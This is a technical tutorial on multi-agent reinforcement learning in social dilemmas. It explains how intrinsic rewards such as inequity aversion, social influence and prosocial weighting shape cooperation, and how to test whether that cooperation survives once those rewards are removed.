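# Testing whether cooperation trained with added social rewards survives without them

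## The games, the added rewards and the four tests

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Much work in this field concerns social dilemmas, which are games where each player can gain by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly. Shared fisheries and the upkeep of an irrigation system used by many farms both have this structure.

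Agents that learn only from their own rewards tend to settle into the outcome that is bad for everyone. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried adding a second, artificial reward for fairness, for influence over other agents, or for other agents' gains. Groups trained this way often cooperate, but it is frequently unclear whether the agents have become good at cooperating or are just pursuing the extra reward. If they are just pursuing it, they would stop cooperating or lose out to selfish partners without it.

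### Two matrix games

The simplest social dilemmas can be written as a small table of payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026). The first number in each cell goes to the player who picks the row.

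| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. The player gets 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. If both players defect, they get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

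*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines social dilemmas using four payoffs: R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; T, the temptation payoff for a lone defector; and S, the "sucker" payoff for a lone cooperator. A game is a social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, if 2R exceeds T + S (so that cooperating together beats taking turns at exploiting each other), and if players have at least one of two motives for defecting, greed or fear. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Greed means that a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating (T > R), and fear means that a player does better by defecting against a defector than by cooperating (P > S).

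In the Stag Hunt, the only reason not to cooperate is fear that the partner won't. Each player either hunts a stag, which takes two, or forages for mushrooms, which anyone can do alone. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) starts its experiments with a version in which two hunters get 2 each, a forager gets 1 whatever the partner does, and a lone hunter gets g, which varies but is always less than 1. The game has two equilibria, one where both players hunt and one where both forage, and both players prefer the first. A player who expects the partner to hunt with probability p gets 2p + g(1 − p) on average from hunting and 1 from foraging, so hunting is better only if p is above (1 − g)/(2 − g). This threshold is one half when g = 0. When g = −4 it is five sixths, so foraging is better whenever the player sees more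 than a one-in-six chance that the partner will forage.

In the Stag Hunt, two players who are hunting together have no reason to stop, whereas in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma each player always has a reason to defect. Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma changes this because players can then respond to what their partners did in earlier rounds. In the best-known strategy of this kind, tit-for-tat, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. This is an example of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating with partners who cooperate and stopping with those who do not. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that strategies that depend on history can support mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Stag Hunt they add nothing better than the joint hunt, which is already an equilibrium.

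### Cleanup and Harvest

Real social dilemmas seldom come down to one choice. Cooperation comes in degrees, its effects are delayed, and a player has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. Researchers therefore use sequential social dilemmas, which run over many time steps. In these games, an agent cooperates or defects through its whole policy, which is its complete rule for choosing actions from what it observes, rather than through a single move.

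Two such games, Cleanup and Harvest, recur throughout this literature, mostly in the form given in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Five agents move around a grid, each seeing only a window of 15 by 15 cells. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and waste collects in a river some distance away. New waste appears with probability 0.5 on each step until it covers 40 per cent of the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing at 40 per cent. Each episode starts with the river just past that point, so no apples grow until a player cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward. It works only at short range, so the cleaner has to leave the field, and the players who stay behind eat the apples that the cleaning produces. This makes Cleanup a public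 goods dilemma, in which one player gives up reward to supply something that all can use.

Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which agents are tempted to take too much of a shared resource. The probability that an apple regrows in an empty cell depends on how many apples remain within two steps of it. The probability per time step is 0.05 with three or more neighbours, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. An apple therefore takes about 20 steps to regrow in a dense patch and about 200 steps in a cell with one neighbour left, while a patch that the agents have stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends at step 1,000. Agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked, which is useful only if the others leave them too.

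Agents in both games also carry a fining beam. A hit takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, and a miss takes nothing. Agents can use the beam to punish each other, but each hit removes as much reward from the group as 51 apples bring in.

Versions of the games differ, and scores from one do not carry over to another. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant called HarvestPatch, in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch permanently stops producing them once an agent takes its last apple. Some other versions have a beam that temporarily removes the target from play instead of fining it. The games remain in use. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes variants with hidden rules for teams of large language models to play.

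### Independent learners

In most of the experiments each agent is a neural network that takes in its own view of the grid and puts out a probability for each action. A second output of the network estimates how much reward is still to come. When an action turns out better than the estimate, training raises the probability of that action in similar situations; when it turns out worse, training lowers it. Hughes and colleagues used a method of this family called A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), and many later studies use PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Over millions of steps agent $i$ comes to maximise its expected discounted sum of rewards,

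$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_i^{t},$$

where $r_i^t$ is its reward at time step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, an apple a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. That already tilts a learner in Harvest towards eating early.

Learning is "independent" when each agent updates from its own reward alone and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Because the other agents are also learning, that environment changes as their policies change, and behavior that earned a high reward earlier in training may not do so later. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that if independent learners settle on fixed strategies, they have reached a Nash equilibrium. For shaped agents, which train with an added social reward, this is an equilibrium of the game defined by their training rewards,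 and it may not be an equilibrium of the original game. The next section explains how to tell whether an added reward has changed the equilibria.

The usual alternative to individual reward is a common reward, where every agent gets the same amount, typically the group's total. This removes the conflict of interest between agents, but it also makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped.

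### Reading a Schelling diagram

A payoff table shows whether a game with two players and two actions is a dilemma, but a game with five players and a thousand steps has no such table. Researchers instead use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It plots what one player would earn by cooperating and by defecting, for each possible number of cooperators among the other players.

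Here $\ell$ is the number of other players who cooperate, and $R_c(n)$ and $R_d(n)$ are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors in a group with $n$ cooperators. The two curves are $R_c(\ell+1)$, since a player who cooperates adds one to the number of cooperators, and $R_d(\ell)$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, as the partner switches from defecting to cooperating, the payoff for cooperating rises from 0 to 3 and the payoff for defecting rises from 1 to 4, so the defection line is always higher. In the Stag Hunt the lines cross, because the payoff for foraging stays at 1 while the payoff for hunting rises from g to 2.

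Hughes and colleagues count an $N$-player game as a sequential social dilemma when it meets three conditions. Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. A cooperator does better among cooperators than alone among defectors. Defecting beats cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. On the diagram, the right-hand end of the cooperation curve must be higher than the left-hand ends of both curves, and the defection curve must be above the cooperation curve at one or both ends.

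The diagrams require cooperators and defectors, which researchers have produced in two ways. Hughes and colleagues altered the games to force the behaviour. In Harvest, they barred some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cooperation. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) kept the rules the same and varied the training. They took cooperators from groups trained with a common reward and defectors from groups trained with individual rewards, then averaged the payoffs over 30 episodes. Both kinds of diagram depend on the agents' particular policies as well as the game, so better-trained cooperators could produce a different curve.

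The diagrams in SocialJax show a difference between the two games that isn't obvious from the rules. In its version of Cleanup, the motive to defect is greed. Apples grow only if at least three players clean, and once enough others are cleaning, a player gains by staying in the field. In its open version of Harvest, the motive is fear. If all the others hold back, a player does best by holding back too, but a single defector who eats the last apple of each patch severely harms everyone else. So Harvest, at least with the policies used in the diagrams, is closer to a Stag Hunt than to a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation there has a better chance of lasting without outside support.

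### The added rewards

The extrinsic reward is the reward the game itself gives, such as one point per apple. An intrinsic reward is an extra term that the designer adds to an agent's training reward. The agent learns from the sum of the two. McKee and colleagues borrow a related distinction from social psychology. The "given matrix" holds the payoffs that the rules set, and the "effective matrix" holds those payoffs as a player with social preferences weighs them. An agent trained with an intrinsic reward learns to play the effective matrix, but an observer who counts its apples is measuring payoffs in the given matrix.

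Four kinds of intrinsic reward come up again and again.

**Inequity aversion.** Hughes and colleagues adapted this reward from a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which people dislike both earning less than others and earning more. The original model compares final payoffs in one-shot games. In Cleanup or Harvest two agents rarely eat on the same step, so a step-by-step comparison would register inequality at every bite. The remedy is a running total for each agent that fades with time:

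$$e_i^{t} = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^{t}.$$

Here $e_i^t$ is agent $i$'s smoothed reward at step $t$, $r_i^t$ its extrinsic reward at that step, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $\lambda$ a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how fast the past fades. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.9, an apple from ten steps ago would still count for about 0.35. The agent then trains on

$$\hat r_i^{t} = r_i^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{envy}_i^{t} - \beta\,\mathrm{guilt}_i^{t},$$

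where $\hat r_i^t$ is the training reward and the two penalties are

$$\mathrm{envy}_i^{t} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\,e_j^{t}>e_i^{t}}\left(e_j^{t}-e_i^{t}\right), \qquad \mathrm{guilt}_i^{t} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\,e_j^{t}<e_i^{t}}\left(e_i^{t}-e_j^{t}\right).$$

$N$ is the number of agents. The term with weight $\alpha$ is disadvantageous inequity aversion, or envy, which penalizes agent $i$ for earning less than others and sums over the agents $j$ who are ahead of $i$. The term with weight $\beta$ is advantageous inequity aversion, or guilt, which penalizes $i$ for earning more and sums over the agents who are behind. Both sums are divided by $N-1$, the number of other agents.

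Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with very unequal weights, $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. Suppose one of five agents has a smoothed reward of 3 and the other four have 1 each. The leader's guilt penalty is then 0.1 per step, a tenth of the reward for an apple, while an envious agent among the other four would lose 2.5 per step. The envious agent can reduce its penalty by earning more, or by using the beam to make the leader earn less.

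**Social influence.** Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for actions that change what other agents do. For agent $k$ the influence reward at step $t$ is

$$c_k^{t} = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\,p(a_j^{t}\mid a_k^{t}, s_j^{t})\;\big\|\;p(a_j^{t}\mid s_j^{t})\,\right].$$

Here $a_k^t$ is the action that $k$ took, $a_j^t$ is the action of another agent $j$, and $s_j^t$ is what $j$ observes. The first distribution gives the probabilities of $j$'s actions given what $k$ did. The second averages those probabilities over all the actions $k$ might have taken, weighting each by how likely $k$ was to take it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two are the same and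 positive otherwise.

For instance, suppose $k$ goes left or right with equal probability, and $j$ cleans the river with probability 0.9 if $k$ goes left and 0.1 if $k$ goes right. Averaged over $k$'s options, the probability that $j$ cleans is 0.5. When $k$ goes left, it receives a reward equal to the divergence between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), which is about 0.37. If $j$ ignored $k$, this reward would be zero. The training reward is a weighted sum, $\hat r_k^t = a\,r_k^t + b\,c_k^t$, where $r_k^t$ is the extrinsic reward and the designer picks the weights $a$ and $b$.

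This formula doesn't include any agent's welfare, so an agent could earn the influence reward by helping another agent or by getting in its way. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be non-cooperative. The reward has three versions. The basic version takes the probabilities directly from the other agents' networks and rewards only some members of the group, not the agents they influence. The second rewards influence through messages on a communication channel. In the third, each agent learns its own model of the others and uses it to estimate its influence.

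**Prosocial reward.** The most direct method is to count other agents' extrinsic rewards along with one's own. For two players Peysakhovich and Lerer use a weighted sum, which extends to $N$ players as

$$\hat r_i = (1-\rho)\,r_i + \frac{\rho}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j,$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own extrinsic reward, the $r_j$ are those of the others, and $\rho$ is the share of weight that goes to them. At $\rho = 0$ the agent is selfish. In a two-player game $\rho = 0.5$ weighs both players equally, and $\rho = 1$ makes the agent indifferent to its own earnings. With five players equal weight requires $\rho = 0.8$, at which point every agent has the same training reward and the common-reward case returns. Jaques and colleagues tried a close relative that keeps the agent's own reward whole and adds a multiple of the others' total.

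**Social value orientation.** McKee and colleagues took from psychology the idea that people differ in how they like rewards to fall between themselves and others, and expressed it as an angle. If $r_i$ is an agent's own reward and $\bar r_{-i}$ the average reward of everyone else, the observed reward angle is

$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),$$

and the agent trains on

$$\hat r_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\mathrm{SVO}} - \theta\right|,$$

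where $\theta^{\mathrm{SVO}}$ is the target angle that the designer assigns and $w$ sets how much a departure from it costs. In practice the angle uses smoothed rewards, as inequity aversion does. A target of 0° is individualistic, 45° is prosocial in the sense of equal earnings, and 90° is altruistic.

The angle ignores the size of the rewards, so a group in which everyone eats one apple meets a 45° target as perfectly as a group in which everyone eats a hundred, and only the extrinsic term separates them. A selfish baseline without shaping needs $w = 0$, because an agent with a target of 0° is still penalized when the others earn anything and its observed angle moves off the target.

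The four rewards also differ in the information an agent needs. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, stress that inequity aversion and social value orientation, in their usual form, assume that agents can see one another's rewards. The prosocial sum also requires those rewards, at least during training. Influence requires only the other agents' actions, once an agent has a model of those agents. In the experiments of Hughes and colleagues, each agent also observed the smoothed rewards of all players, so its policy could come to depend on them. Removing the penalty from the reward leaves these observations in place, so a test has to specify whether the agents keep them.

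### Four tests

Suppose five agents with a guilt penalty keep the river in Cleanup clean. The penalty may have helped them through a difficult stretch of learning, and they would now keep cleaning without it. Or cleaning may be worthwhile only because of the penalty, and they would stop if it were removed. They may have learned to respond to one another, or they may clean whatever the others do, which works only because nobody in the group takes advantage. The training curve looks alike in all these cases. Four tests distinguish them, and each changes something that the others leave fixed.

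| Test | Added reward | Partners | Who learns during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on extrinsic reward | Left out of the score | The same shaped group | Nobody needs to |
| Withdrawal | Gone from training | The same group, also without it | Everyone |
| Training alongside unshaped partners | Kept by the shaped agents only | Agents with extrinsic reward only | Everyone |
| Frozen agents with unfamiliar partners | Left out of the score | Policies absent from training | Nobody |

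**Scoring on extrinsic reward** leaves the group unchanged and counts only apples and fines. An agent's total over an episode is its individual return, and the sum or mean over all agents is the collective return. Shaped and unshaped groups can't be compared on their training rewards, which contain different terms, but they can be compared on this score. It can show that a fairness penalty left all agents equally poor, or that the fines needed to enforce restraint cancelled out what the restraint saved. All the other tests use this scoring. But every agent in the group learned under the added reward and meets only others that did, so a high score is consistent with every explanation in the example above.

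**Withdrawal** removes the intrinsic reward and lets the agents keep learning from extrinsic reward. It is the only one of the four tests that shows whether the game's own payoffs can then sustain cooperation. A frozen policy, meaning a trained policy that no longer learns, cannot show this because it will keep cleaning the river whatever the payoffs are. The likely result depends on the game. Two learners who hunt stags together have no incentive to stop, whereas two who cooperate unconditionally in the Prisoner's Dilemma can each gain by defecting as soon as the intrinsic reward is removed. The test also needs to run long enough, since agents with almost deterministic policies rarely try defection, and cooperation may survive a short run only for that reason. Because all the agents had the intrinsic reward and then lost it, withdrawal does not show how such an agent would do against one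 that never had it.

**Training alongside unshaped partners** tests that case. An unshaped partner is a co-player that trains only on its own extrinsic reward. Because it can learn throughout training how far it can exploit the shaped agents, it tests them more thoroughly than any fixed policy. The test can end in exploitation, where the shaped agent keeps cooperating while its partner profits, or in collapse, where cooperation stops and everyone loses. It can also succeed, if the shaped agent's behaviour makes cooperating the partner's best course. Individual returns for both sides have to be reported separately, because the collective return can rise in exploitation as well as in success, even while the shaped agent's own return falls. The shaped agent still receives its added reward and keeps learning during this test, so even a good result may depend on both.

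**Pairing frozen agents with unfamiliar partners** removes those supports. The standard protocol is Melting Pot, introduced by Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. The paper gives the example of self-driving cars, which have to drive well among unfamiliar drivers whether they turn out to be a small minority of the traffic or most of it. In the protocol, the agents under test, called the focal population, train in a game with no limit on training. The testers then fill some of the places with a background population of policies that the focal agents never encountered in training. During the test, no agent learns or has privileged access to other agents' rewards. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority, and the test mostly shows whether their cooperation withstands a few strangers. In visitor mode,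 they are the minority, and the test shows whether they can adapt to the conventions of the group they have joined. The score is the average extrinsic return of the focal agents alone. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) suggests also recording the background population's return, as a sign of harm to bystanders.

Because the policies are fixed in this test, an agent can adjust only within an episode, and only if it has already learned to notice and respond to how the others behave. No other test isolates that ability. Withdrawal and mixed training both let the agent's policy keep changing. Melting Pot also has a universalisation mode, in which copies of one policy fill every place. This mode reveals whether an agent does well only because others do the cleaning.

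A low score with strangers can have more than one cause, however. Agents trained together may have overfitted to one another's habits, as the Melting Pot researchers warn, and may fail with a willing partner who behaves differently. The choice of partners matters just as much. An agent that always cooperates looks good among cooperators, as does one that always defects among defectors, so identifying a conditional cooperator requires a background population with both kinds of partner.

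## Work out whether the added reward changes the game

All four tests need trained agents, but a designer can predict much of their results on paper. The designer starts from the cooperative outcome and checks, using only the extrinsic rewards, whether any player could gain by changing only its own behaviour. If none could, cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. An added reward can then help learners reach it, and they have no incentive to leave once that reward is gone. If some player could gain, the added reward has replaced the original game with a different one, and the agents' cooperation is an equilibrium only of the new game. In that case, the check is worth repeating for one shaped agent and one unshaped partner, because shaped groups that look equally cooperative can fail in very different ways.

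### The Prisoner's Dilemma

With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 from the previous section, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, so any added reward that produces cooperation has changed the game.

A player who cooperates instead of defecting loses 1 point and gives the partner 3, whatever the partner does. Suppose an agent trains on its own reward plus $w$ times its partner's. It loses 1 point and gains $3w$ by cooperating, so it prefers to cooperate once $w$ exceeds 1/3. Cooperation is then dominant, meaning it is the better choice against every partner, so the agent cooperates even with a defector. A partner trained only on its own reward will defect, and the agent will get 0 points to the partner's 4 in the original game.

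The defector is exploiting the shaped agent, and further training does not change that. With $w = 0.5$, the shaped agent's training reward against a defector is 2 if it cooperates and 1.5 if it defects, so cooperating is already its best policy. The pair's collective return is 4, twice the return from mutual defection, so the pairing looks like an improvement on that measure.

Guilt has a different effect. An agent that defects on a cooperator finishes 4 points ahead, so with guilt weight $\beta$ its reward is $4 - 4\beta$. Cooperating gives it 3, so cooperation is a best reply to a cooperator when $\beta$ is at least 1/4. Against a defector the agent is never ahead, so guilt doesn't change its reward, and it defects to get 1 instead of 0. An unshaped partner always defects, so cooperation collapses into mutual defection with 1 point each. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) reach the same conclusion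 for people in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*: cooperation is an equilibrium if both players feel enough guilt, but if only one does, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

Even two guilty agents may fail to cooperate, because their game also has two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. Each agent prefers to cooperate only if it expects the other to cooperate with probability above $1/(4\beta)$, which is one half at $\beta = 0.5$. Envy raises this threshold, because an envious agent loses more by cooperating with a defector. With $\beta = 0.5$ and an envy weight of 1, the threshold is five sixths.

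The same calculation applies to the target angles used by McKee and colleagues. The table gives an agent's training reward for each outcome, with angles in radians.

| Training reward | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic only | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Plus half the partner's reward | 4.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Guilt, β = 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
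| Target angle 45°, w = 2 | 3 | −1.57 | 2.43 | 1 |
| Target angle 90°, w = 2 | 1.43 | 0 | 0.86 | −0.57 |

An agent facing a cooperator chooses between "both cooperate" and "only the agent defects". An agent facing a defector chooses between the outcomes in the other two columns. With a target of 45°, the agent behaves like a guilty agent and defects against defectors. With a target of 90°, it cooperates with everyone, so defectors can exploit it. With either target, the agent starts cooperating with cooperators at a weight of about 1.27, so a test within the shaped group would not distinguish the two targets.

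The social influence reward has no row because it can't be written as a fixed number in each cell. It depends on how the partner's action probabilities respond to the agent's action. In a single simultaneous round the partner cannot respond, so the influence reward is zero and the equilibria don't change.

These results can change if one player moves first and the other sees the move. A guilty second mover then copies the first mover's choice. A selfish first mover gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which people moving first cooperated much more often than people moving simultaneously. By contrast, a second mover that gives its partner's reward a weight above 1/3 cooperates after either move, so a selfish first mover defects and gets 4. Guilt can thus produce conditional cooperation, but only where agents can see their partners'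 moves in time to respond.

### A Stag Hunt

In the next game a forager earns a little more when the partner goes off to hunt alone.

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 4, 4 | −1, 3 |
| **Forage** | 3, −1 | 2, 2 |

A player who leaves the joint hunt gets 3 instead of 4, so hunting together is an equilibrium without any added reward. Foraging together is also an equilibrium, because a player who leaves to hunt alone gets −1 instead of 2. An agent that expects its partner to hunt with probability $p$ gets $5p - 1$ on average from hunting and $p + 2$ from foraging, so it prefers to hunt only if $p$ is above 3/4.

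If the agent now counts its partner's reward equally with its own, the joint hunt is worth 8 to it, joint foraging 4, and either mixed outcome 2. Hunting has an expected value of $6p + 2$ and foraging $4 - 2p$, so the agent prefers to hunt whenever $p$ is above 1/4. The added reward leaves both equilibria in place but makes the better one much easier to reach.

In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to take either action. Foraging is risk-dominant under the extrinsic reward, and hunting is risk-dominant under the shaped reward. This difference matters for learners that begin by acting more or less at random. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium over the one that gives everyone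 the highest reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer tried prosocial rewards in games of this kind for much the same reason.

Removing the added reward returns the threshold to 3/4. A pair that hunts nearly all the time is safely above it, but a pair that still forages on half of its turns would drift back to foraging. A designer who removes the reward too early could therefore wrongly conclude that the game does not support cooperation.

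An unshaped partner is also less of a threat here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the shaped agent hunts reliably, its partner earns 4 by joining the hunt and 3 by foraging. While the partner is learning this, the shaped agent loses a point every time it hunts alone.

### Five players and a public good

Fehr and Schmidt work out how many selfish players it takes to stop a larger group from cooperating. Each of $n$ players has an endowment $y$ and contributes some amount $g_i$ of it to a common fund. Player $i$ earns

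$$x_i = y - g_i + a\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j, \qquad \frac{1}{n} < a < 1,$$

where $a$ is what each contributed point returns to every player. A contributor loses $1 - a$ on each point, while the group as a whole gains. The Prisoner's Dilemma above is the two-player case with $a = 3/4$ and an endowment of 4 that players contribute whole or not at all, after subtracting 3 from every payoff.

A player for whom $a + \beta < 1$ contributes nothing, whatever the others do. Guilt can add at most $\beta$ to the return on a point, and the total still falls short of the point's cost. Let $k$ be the number of such players. If $k/(n-1)$ is greater than $a/2$, the only equilibrium is the one where nobody contributes. Equilibria with contributions do exist if

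$$\frac{k}{n-1} < \frac{a+\beta_j-1}{\alpha_j+\beta_j}$$

for every player $j$ with $a + \beta_j > 1$. In those equilibria the $k$ players give nothing and all the others give the same amount. The envy weight $\alpha_j$ is in the denominator, so the more a player minds earning less than the free riders, the fewer of them it takes to end its contributions.

With five players, one of them selfish, and a return of 0.5, $k/(n-1)$ is 1/4, which equals $a/2$ exactly. Fehr and Schmidt's proof covers this boundary case, so one selfish player is enough to rule out cooperation, however high the other four players' guilt weights are. At a return of 0.75, the other four can go on contributing alongside one free rider if their envy and guilt weights are 0.6 each, but not if their envy weight rises to 1.

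These results assume that everyone's envy is at least as strong as their guilt. Fehr and Schmidt based that assumption on evidence about people, but designers often train agents with guilt alone. With $\alpha = 0$, the inequality above lets four guilty agents keep cooperating alongside one free rider at a return of 0.5 if $\beta$ is above 2/3. With two free riders, $\beta$ would have to be above 1. Fehr and Schmidt exclude such values because a person with that much guilt would throw money away just to reduce their lead over others, but a designer can still choose one.

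For agents with a prosocial reward, by contrast, contributing is dominant in this game once the share of weight they put on others, $\rho$, exceeds $1 - a$, however many players free ride. Suppose the endowment is 1 and the return $a$ is 0.5. If four prosocial agents contribute and one player free rides, each contributor earns 2 points and the free rider earns 3. The contributors are being exploited, but they still earn twice the 1 point they would get if nobody contributed. A contributor earns less than 1 only when the other four players all free ride. A report that a shaped agent earned less than its partners should therefore also give what it would have earned had cooperation stopped.

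Punishment can restore what selfish players destroy. Fehr and Schmidt add a second stage in which every player sees the contributions and can pay $c$ points to take 1 point from another player. Selfish players never pay for this. An envious player may, because each point taken from a free rider narrows the gap between them. Cooperation is an equilibrium if the group contains $n'$ enforcers, each with $a + \beta_i \geq 1$ and

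$$c < \frac{\alpha_i}{(n-1)(1+\alpha_i)-(n'-1)(\alpha_i+\beta_i)}.$$

The first requirement makes an enforcer willing to contribute when the others do, and the second makes its threat to punish credible. One enforcer can be enough to sustain cooperation. In a group of five, an enforcer with an envy weight of 1 will punish if $c$ is below 0.125, and the four selfish players then contribute because they no longer gain from free riding. So envy supports cooperation if players can punish, but otherwise hurts it.

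In Cleanup and Harvest, the fining beam takes 50 points from its target and 1 from the agent that fires it, so $c = 0.02$. At that value, an envy weight of about 0.09 satisfies the second requirement. The comparison is loose because Fehr and Schmidt's enforcers fine a free rider just enough to bring its earnings level with their own, while the beam always takes 50. Zero contributions also remain an equilibrium when punishment is available. Fehr and Schmidt expect people to settle on full contributions because that outcome is efficient and treats everyone alike, but this gives little reason to expect the same of agents that start out behaving randomly.

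The theory roughly fits human behaviour. In the experiments without punishment that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 per cent of 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the final round. In an experiment with punishment, about 80 per cent contributed everything. In a test they call crude, Fehr and Schmidt used preferences inferred from bargaining games to estimate a 2.56 per cent chance that four random people would all feel enough guilt to cooperate, and a 61 per cent chance that a group of four would contain enough enforcers.

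### The self-interest level

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) extend the idea of a threshold for a particular reward to a measure of the game itself. Suppose each player keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, which gives the same formula as the prosocial reward with $s = 1 - \rho$. The self-interest level $s^*$ is the largest share that players can keep while each still prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses $s$ and receives $3(1-s)$ from the partner's gain. These are equal at $s = 3/4$ and cooperation is dominant below that, so $s^* = 3/4$. A high level means that a little concern for others is enough for cooperation. The lowest possible level is $1/n$, where all $n$ players share a common reward.

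Willis and colleagues, however, mean actual payments, which change what happens to a cooperator who meets a defector. Suppose both players have signed a contract to keep 70 per cent of their points and give the rest to each other. If one defects, it gets 2.8 points, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and the cooperator gets 1.2. A shaped agent with $\rho = 0.3$ has the same preferences as this cooperator but receives no payment, and an unshaped partner that defects keeps all 4 points. The self-interest level therefore gives the minimum weight that a prosocial reward needs, but it does not guarantee that agents with that weight are safe from exploitation.

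Larger groups often need more shared interest. Willis and colleagues extend the Prisoner's Dilemma to three players and split a cooperator's gift of 3 equally between the other two. The share of its own reward that each player can keep then falls from 3/4 to 3/5. With five players under the same rule, it falls to 3/7. In another version, the whole gift goes to one particular neighbour. Each player can still keep 3/4 if it shares only with the player whose choice affects it, but only 3/5 if it shares equally with both others.

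Cooperation can also come in degrees. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which players contribute up to a dollar each to a public fund. The fund multiplies the first part of every contribution by $k_1$ and the rest by a smaller factor $k_2$, then splits the total equally. With five players, $k_1 = 3$ and $k_2 = 2$, players who keep between 40 and 60 per cent of their rewards contribute only the first part. They contribute the full dollar only if they keep less than 40 per cent. The paper also estimates the self-interest level in three Melting Pot games, where no formula is available, by training agents.

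The self-interest level is a stricter test than this section's opening question, because it requires cooperation to be dominant. In a Stag Hunt, joint cooperation is already an equilibrium, yet Willis and colleagues find a level of 2/3 for their version, because hunting must also be the better choice for a player who expects the partner to forage. An older measure, the selfishness level, comes closer to the opening question. It is the smallest fraction of the group's total payoff that each player must receive as a bonus for the best joint outcome to become an equilibrium. It is 1/2 for the Prisoner's Dilemma above and zero for the Stag Hunt.

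### Rewards that leave the equilibria alone

One family of added rewards never changes the equilibria of any game. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found it for a single learner. The designer assigns each state $s$ of the environment a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and when the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ the agent receives

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

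The agent is paid for entering a promising state and gives the payment back on leaving it. Over an episode the discounted sum is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because every term except the first potential cancels. The agent cannot affect the state it starts in, so this potential-based shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy. Policies that were best before are still best. The final state of an episode needs a potential of zero, since otherwise the agent would keep a payment that depends on where it finished.

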